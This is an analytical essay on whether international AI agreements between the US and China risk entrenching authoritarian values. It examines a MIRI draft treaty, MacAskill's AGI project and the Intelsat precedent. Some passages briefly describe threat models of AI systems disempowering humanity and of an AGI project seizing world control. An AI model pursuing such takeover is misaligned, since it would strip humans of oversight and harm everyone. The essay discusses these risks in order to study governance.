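Multiplying S by F is accurate only if the futures that an agreement saves are as good as the others. They may be worse, because a world that narrowly avoids disaster is probably badly run in other ways.

Forethought illustrates this with two equally likely worlds. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 19%, while the badly run world has a 38% risk and an F of 1%. The averages are a 20% risk and an F of 10%. But 38 of every 40 catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so someone who prevents a catastrophe has a 95% chance of being in that world. The future they save therefore has an average F of only 1.9%, about a fifth of what the simple model suggests.

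This weakens the case for the agreement considerably. In the original example, cooperation saves a tenth of all worlds, each worth 0.45 on average. If each were worth only a fifth of that, the agreement could raise the chance of bad lock-in in the other surviving worlds from 10% to just over 12%, rather than to 20%, before it did more harm than good.

But cooperation might also improve how a badly run world is governed. Governments that learn to verify a limit on AI may get better at handling the next danger, which would raise both S and F. Whether this happens depends on how they use the time the agreement gives them. If the Communist Party spends it installing surveillance cameras and the United States spends it building weapons, the agreement will have prevented a catastrophe without fixing any of the world's old problems.

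### What a catastrophe leaves behind

The original example gives every catastrophe a value of 0, but AI systems that killed or disempowered humanity would probably build their own civilisation, whose value need not be 0. Someone who thinks an AI takeover would be bad in the long run is judging that civilisation's values to be worse than ours. Forethought points out that it would be odd to judge this confidently while claiming that nobody can tell whether American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better future.

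People who favour cooperation on any terms can't consistently dismiss the entrenchment of bad values as too speculative and then rely on a similarly speculative judgement about AI. This doesn't make the two dangers equal, since human governments, even hostile ones, probably have more in common with one another than with an AI system whose goals nobody chose. If the future under such an AI were worth 0.1 instead of 0, the break-even chance in the original example would fall from 20% to 17.8%.

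Even after human extinction, another civilisation might take our place. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If no species on Earth did, he sees about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If these replacements did as well as humans on average, preventing human extinction would be worth perhaps 75% less in the long run than it first appears. If every catastrophe in the original example were an extinction of this kind, the break-even chance would fall to 12.5%.

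This discount matters more for a pandemic than for an AI takeover. An AI system that took over would probably use the resources that another species or an alien civilisation would otherwise inherit, and might do something worthless with them. An agreement that prevents an AI takeover therefore keeps most of its value even if replacement civilisations are likely.

### The value of being able to change course

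People who sign an agreement may later discover that one of its values was wrong, but the mistake need not become locked in if they can still change it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agreement contains a seriously bad value. If the agreement can't be changed, the chance of bad lock-in is also 30%, above the 20% break-even. If later governments would notice and correct the mistake half the time, the chance falls to 15%, and the agreement becomes worth signing.

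But governments that can correct an agreement can also abandon it. If this possibility meant that S rose to 0.85 instead of 0.90, the break-even chance would drop from 20% to 15.3%, erasing nearly all the benefit of flexibility. Flexibility would be most valuable if governments could change what an agreement protects but couldn't quickly resume a dangerous race.

MacAskill's main goal is a state he calls "viatopia", from which society could reach a very good future without knowing in advance what that future looks like. He thinks it would probably have very little existential risk, many competing moral views, and careful methods for making big decisions. An AI agreement could help lower existential risk, but it would make it harder to maintain many competing moral views if it protected governments that silence dissent.

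An open future is also worth much more if many people have the option to change course. Forethought thinks a permanent dictator would be unlikely to reflect for a century and then give up power, though this is possible in theory. It argues that people who become dictators are more prone to narcissism and sadism than most, and that nobody would force them to hear opposing arguments.

### People living under repression now

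In the S × F model, the treatment of a prisoner in Xinjiang today matters only through its possible effect on the distant future. Many people would find this reason enough to reject the model. MacAskill accepts that we have special obligations to people alive now, and says these obligations generally favour survival. They do when the danger is that everyone dies. Forethought calculates that Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country, based on the US government's usual figure of about $10 million per life. People who don't care about future generations could therefore still want an agreement that makes such a catastrophe less likely.

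Obligations to people under authoritarian rule are more complicated, because an agreement could both save their lives and prolong their repression. To use invented numbers again, suppose an agreement cuts the chance that everyone dies soon by one percentage point, but raises the chance that China spends an extra 20 years under dictatorship by five points. For China's 1.4 billion people, the expected gain is 14 million lives, or 560 million years of life if each person had 40 years left. The expected loss is 1.4 billion years of political freedom. Chinese citizens would gain on balance if a year of freedom were worth less than about five months of life.

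Reasonable people could disagree about that, and the average hides large differences between people. A shopkeeper who avoids politics might gladly accept the agreement, while a Uyghur in a camp might refuse it. Everyone outside China would gain safety and suffer almost none of the harm, which is a reason to be suspicious when foreigners favor it. But the same suspicion applies to foreigners who would accept a higher risk of war to keep up pressure on Beijing, since many of the dead would be Chinese.

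### Objections to adding up value

Some people reject the assumption that a future can be many times better than one that already seems wonderful. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future in which a hundred billion happy people live in freedom, without war or environmental destruction. Few of us would trade that future for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. If that intuition is right, there is an upper limit to how good a future can be, and any decent future comes close to it. Survival would then matter more than small improvements, which favours cooperation as long as the worst an agreement could do is make a good world slightly less free.

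The same view has alarming implications if there is a limit to how good a future can be but not to how bad it can be. People could eventually reach roughly 10²² star systems. If a happy society on one planet is already close to the limit, a future that filled all of those systems with suffering would be about 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a tiny chance of such a future would then make human extinction preferable. *Beyond Existential Risk* treats this as a problem for the view. It is also a reason not to decide whether to sign a treaty based only on the most extreme lock-in imaginable.

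Others object to weighing one person's freedom against another's safety. They may believe that a government must never help oppress innocent people, however much good would come of it. This belief still permits many agreements. The United States would not be oppressing anyone by signing a cap on AI training that said nothing about human rights, but it would be if it handed exiled dissidents to Chinese police to get China's signature. On this view, governments can use S × F to choose among agreements that wrong nobody, but not to justify handing over the dissidents.

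MacAskill replies that even people who reject consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine what is right, need some way to say that one future is worse than another. He does not claim that people should always do whatever produces the best outcome. Many moral philosophers who believe in strict prohibitions allow exceptions to prevent an enormous disaster. They still have to consider probabilities, because they must decide whether reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point justifies sending a dissident back to prison.

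## Treaty terms meant to prevent lock-in

Governments would face fewer such dilemmas if a treaty could make AI safer without helping rulers who imprison dissidents. Two detailed drafts include terms that might do this. One is a restraint agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. The other is MacAskill's plan for a joint project run by a coalition of democracies.

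### Narrow scope

A treaty that covers only one danger gives governments less room to write their values into it, and leaves most rivalry and criticism untouched. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from MIRI that aims for this narrow scope. The parties would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A government that regards dissent as a catastrophe would have little room to use that definition against dissenters.

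The draft turns this promise into limits on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover some existing kinds of training. People could keep using existing models, and developers could get exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had proposed a moratorium above a similar kind of threshold.

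MIRI's draft does not include the kind of sovereignty guarantee that MacAskill would offer China in exchange for restraint. This omission is good for Chinese dissidents but gives China's leaders less reason to sign. The treaty's scope could also grow, because a technical body could propose lower thresholds and a longer list of forbidden research, and in an emergency its director-general could impose them for 30 days. The American and Chinese governments could each veto such changes, but the veto would not block new powers that both governments want.

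### Monitoring chips instead of the public

The draft avoids general surveillance by monitoring chips. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a registered building. Inspectors would use cameras and power readings to check what the chips were doing. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does. The draft exempts hobbyists' smaller clusters because even 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level.

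This would stop working as training required less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that needs 100,000 H100s to train today would fall below the 16-chip limit in about eight years. They consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

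They would therefore ban conducting, publishing or teaching research that makes training much more efficient. To leave the public alone, governments would have to watch AI researchers closely. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies and about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on banned topics or were working on related ones, monitor their employment, and place auditors in some organisations. A government could use the same information against a researcher who criticised it.

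China already has wide powers to watch its researchers, so the treaty might expand government power more in democracies. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, and suggest transparency, narrow legal authority and control by several countries as safeguards. They also argue that a race would be worse because it might leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. That is a strong reply if superintelligence is near, but if it is 50 years away, researchers would live under these controls for decades before the danger arrived.

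### Divided control

Requiring several governments to agree stops any one of them from single-handedly writing its values into the rules. In MIRI's draft, a council that initially consists of the United States and China makes the main decisions by consensus. But the council must also approve any surprise inspection unanimously, so either country could block an inspection of itself. If China refused to let inspectors into a suspicious data centre, American officials would have to rely on satellites, spies and informers.

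The draft treaty would also allow any party to take "protective actions", including cyberattacks and air strikes, against a country that is building superintelligence or is about to. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. The attacker would have to state its reasons publicly, stop once the danger had passed, and not use the attack to seize territory or overthrow a government. The council would review the attack afterwards, but an American or Chinese vote could block any finding against the attacker.

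The draft would let the council amend the treaty over the objections of every other party. This would give smaller countries little say and entrench the power of the two countries that lead in AI today. The lock-in would still be much weaker than under an AGI-enforced treaty, because human inspectors and soldiers would carry out the treaty and could refuse.

### A right to leave

A right to leave limits how long an agreement can bind a country that has changed its mind. MIRI's draft treaty has no end date, but a party could withdraw on a year's notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. During that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it tried to build superintelligence after leaving, the remaining parties could still attack it to enforce the ban.

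Scher and colleagues have a good reason for this, since without it a country could join, build up a chip industry under the treaty's protection, then leave and race ahead. They mention an even stronger barrier, switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

Such a strict exit rule is easier to defend for a ban on superintelligence than for any other treaty term. If the same treaty also contained a sovereignty guarantee, a new American president who wanted to fund Chinese dissidents again would first have to dismantle much of the American AI industry. Negotiators could avoid this by putting the guarantee in a separate agreement with an easier exit, though China's leaders would then trust the guarantee less.

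### Expiry dates

A treaty with an expiry date ends by default when governments disagree about whether to continue it. Suppose the United States and China review a treaty every ten years, and each independently has an 80% chance of wanting to keep it.

| Rule | Chance of surviving one review | Chance of surviving five |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty ends unless both renew it | 64% | 11% |
| The treaty continues unless both end it | 96% | 82% |

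Both governments want the same things in each row, but the treaty is more than seven times as likely to last 50 years under the second rule. MIRI's draft uses that rule, with a review conference every three years.

An expiry date would make it easier to get rid of a bad value, but would also weaken restraint long before the treaty expired. If a cap on AI training agreed by two governments were due to end in 2040, both would start preparing for a race in the 2030s, and each would see the other doing it.

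Governments could set different expiry rules for different parts of a treaty. The cap could continue until both sides agree that researchers can control more capable systems, while sovereignty guarantees and special privileges would lapse unless both sides renewed them. China's leaders would probably object to giving up powerful AI indefinitely in return for a temporary promise. They might accept if they feared losing control of AI enough to want the cap for its own sake. Otherwise they would want the cap and the guarantees to end together, and the race would then resume.

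### How Intelsat's members renegotiated

MacAskill and Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, describe a temporary arrangement in which the strongest member later gave up power. The United States and its allies built a global system of communications satellites through an organisation called Intelsat. The United States led in the technology and wanted a quick propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. In 1964 it signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia that gave it 60.1% of the votes, a share based mainly on telephone traffic. An American company, Comsat, managed the system.

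The allies had some power from the start. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% of the votes in addition to the American share. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree. The allies also got a promise to renegotiate the arrangement later.

Those talks began in February 1969, and after a series of conferences the members drafted a text based on a compromise from Japan and Australia. The new agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American share of votes at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and transferred management from Comsat to Intelsat by 1979. They also set out how members could create separate regional systems, which the United States had wanted to keep banned.

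By contrast, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members made a temporary privilege permanent after 25 years. One difference is that Intelsat's members had committed to negotiating new rules, while the nuclear treaty required only a decision on how long to extend the old ones. The United States also needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them. Its rivalry with the Soviet Union gave it another reason to share control with its allies, since an American monopoly would have won little goodwill.

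### MacAskill's joint project

MacAskill applies the Intelsat model to AI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would pay one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit.

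The plan would speed up AI at first, because MacAskill wants training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be. He accepts this because a project far ahead of its competitors could pause when the work became dangerous. He also expects the plan to appeal to the United States because it would let the country "entrench its dominance in AI".

The draft treaty is explicitly temporary. Its members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. The hope is that people will design better institutions once they have more time to think and AI systems to help. But the draft does not specify what happens if the members miss the deadline. If the interim rules simply continued, the country that benefits most from them would have a reason to stall.

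An expiry date five years after AGI may also be too late. Forethought argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, able to raise its own army quickly and disarm other powers without a fight. The United States needed foreign ground stations in 1969, but a country that controlled superintelligence might need nothing from its allies. The expiry date would then matter only if other members could still enforce it.

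The voting rules are one way to give them that power. The United States would get 52% of the shares and the eight other founders 15% between them. The plan reserves another 10% for all countries in good standing, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Countries would have votes in proportion to their shares, but companies would have none. The United States could decide ordinary questions alone, but it would take two-thirds of the votes to decide major ones, including what values the AI follows, when to release it, and whether to amend the treaty.

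If every other country opposed the founders, the United States would need all eight of its partners, because the nine have 67% together. But this assumes that other countries have bought shares and can vote. Before anyone buys the last 23%, governments hold only 77% of the shares. The United States has 67.5% of those (52/77), just enough to make major decisions alone if the project counts only votes that someone can cast. MacAskill's summary of the plan prevents this by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, but the draft treaty omits that requirement.

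The summary also includes kill switches, which do not appear in the draft treaty either. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. This would make it harder for an American president to seize the project once it had built AGI. But any one of nine governments, or a hacker who broke into one of their systems, could then stop the work.

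MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the plan, he describes a milder idea from Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own. If the United States owned half of them, its partners could halve the project's computing power but not stop it.

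The founders would also encrypt the AI model and split the key so that six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock it. They could do this with Shamir's secret sharing, in which the key is the point where a curve crosses an axis and each founder gets a different point on the curve. The curve is of a type that takes exactly six points to identify, so any six founders can work out the key, while five learn nothing about it. This protects a stored model well, but the project has to unlock the model to use it, and whoever controls the computers at that moment might be able to copy it.

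### Who can join

Membership rules can keep authoritarian governments from helping to decide what values an AI follows. MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies partly because its members can restrain one another, and partly because he thinks democracies are more likely than dictatorships to encourage moral reflection and compromise.

Forethought also notes that going from one dictator to a coalition that represents 100 million people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from that coalition to the whole world multiplies it by less than 100. This supports a coalition over a dictator, but it is a weak reason to leave out most of humanity. Fewer than one in ten people live in the nine founding countries, and most of those countries are rich and Western, so their governments may share moral blind spots. MacAskill acknowledges that his plan underrepresents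 most people, but thinks the United States would reject anything that gave it less influence.

Leaving China out creates a more immediate danger. If nine countries agree to build superintelligence together and put ten times as much computing into it, China has a strong reason to race them, steal their model or attack their data centres. MacAskill invites China to join later and buy shares, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make that easier. He assumed the United States would refuse to accept China as a founder, so he did not include it. Founding membership would give Beijing less reason to race, but would also give an authoritarian government a say in what values the AI follows.

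MacAskill's solution is to reward countries that stay outside the project but don't race to develop AI. They are in "good standing" if they have not used more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model without permission and have not attacked a member, including through cyberattacks. They could buy access to some of the project's AI systems, trade in AI products and receive a share of the project's profits. The project would also promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all trade related to AI.

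This test doesn't cover how a government treats its citizens. A dictator who jails his critics could easily pass it, and would then receive money, technology and a sovereignty guarantee. The draft reserves 10% of the profits for countries in good standing, with half divided by population and half divided equally, so China would get about 0.9% of the profits, or $9 billion of every $1 trillion. The draft does list a commitment not to use AI to persecute people at home, but as a benefit of good standing rather than a condition for it.

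The plan would therefore do much more to prevent entrenchment by its own members than to keep pressure on outside dictatorships. It would leave any government that gave up frontier training at least as secure as before, and probably richer.

MacAskill has since become less sure that an international project is a good idea. He now gives more weight to the possibility that AI systems will speed up AI research only moderately, and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Either would weaken the case for putting so much power in one organisation. He also worries that a joint project would be slower and more bureaucratic than well-regulated private companies.

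### Human rights conditions

A human rights condition would address what MacAskill's test leaves out. For example, members could stop sharing profits with governments that imprison people for their opinions. But a government that depends on such arrests would probably refuse to sign, and might build its own AI instead.

Democracies can sign human rights agreements on AI among themselves. According to *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*, the European Union, Britain, the United States and others signed a legally binding convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which members of the Council of Europe had negotiated. But in *AI treaty signed by global powers for a safer future*, Yang reports concerns about its exemptions for national security. Governments would probably claim such an exemption for a project to build AGI.

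The United States might also refuse such terms. In February 2025 it declined to sign a declaration in Paris calling for inclusive, ethical and safe AI, which China signed. The American objection was to regulation rather than human rights. Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It* quotes the vice president's claim that regulation could "kill a transformative industry". A government can evidently sign a vague promise without intending to change much, or reject one for reasons that have little to do with rights.

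Some rights would help make a treaty work, which gives even a hostile government a reason to want people in other countries to have them. MIRI's draft treaty would protect people who report secret chips or forbidden training. It would cancel secrecy contracts that prevent such reports, forbid governments from punishing these people or their families, and require other parties to the treaty to offer them asylum. Chinese leaders might accept these protections because they would want American engineers to be able to report American violations.

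These protections would be weaker in practice. A Chinese official could sit in on a researcher's interview with American inspectors, supposedly to prevent misconduct, and few researchers would accuse their government in front of its own official. If China punished an informant, it could use its council vote to block any formal penalty. Asylum would be more reliable, but only for people who managed to get out. The protections also cover only people who report AI violations to governments, not those who criticise the government more generally.

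Another option is to let every country join a limit on dangerous AI but offer money and technology only to those that meet a human rights standard. This would avoid rewarding repression. It would also take away much of what MacAskill's plan offers China for giving up the race, so it would work only if China feared uncontrolled AI or sanctions enough to give up the race anyway. Negotiators could instead include rights commitments that nobody can enforce, as in the Helsinki Accords, and hope that citizens use them. China would find those easier to sign, but they would help only if people in China could still organise around them.

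### Safety research that rivals can share

Governments can cooperate on some safety research without first agreeing on votes or exit terms. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The devices made an accidental war less likely, and were simple enough to explain without revealing how American bombs worked. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) looks for similar opportunities in AI.

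They consider four risks of sharing research. Sharing could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give a rival the chance to do harm, such as by hiding a flaw in shared software. Safety research can easily increase capabilities. For example, developers use human ratings to train models to behave better, which also makes the models more useful.

Bucknall and colleagues find verification and shared protocols the most suitable areas for cooperation. Verification research produces ways to check claims, such as how much computing power a training run used, without necessarily improving any model. The main danger is that inspectors learn too much about a rival's hardware or hide a way to cheat in the tool. Researchers could reduce the risk of cheating by publishing the tool's code and paying anyone who finds a flaw. They could also limit what the tools measure,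 as the Open Skies Treaty did when it restricted surveillance flights to sensors of an agreed resolution.

Shared protocols mostly record what both sides already know. The United States and China could agree on what counts as an AI incident, which would make their planned channel for reporting incidents more useful. Governments can still try to turn a protocol to their advantage, as some have with technical standards.

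Bucknall and colleagues are more cautious about shared infrastructure and joint testing. A rival given access to computers for safety experiments can also use them to train dangerous models, and tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon may reveal military secrets. The researchers do not rule out cooperation in either area, since many general testing tools reveal nothing sensitive.

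Their four risks concern what rival states could do to one another, but safety research could also help a government control its own population. Better methods of making AI follow instructions could keep a system from escaping its makers, but also give a dictator an army that never disobeys him. Most verification research is safer in this respect, because a tool that measures the size of a training run does little to help a government find or silence its critics.
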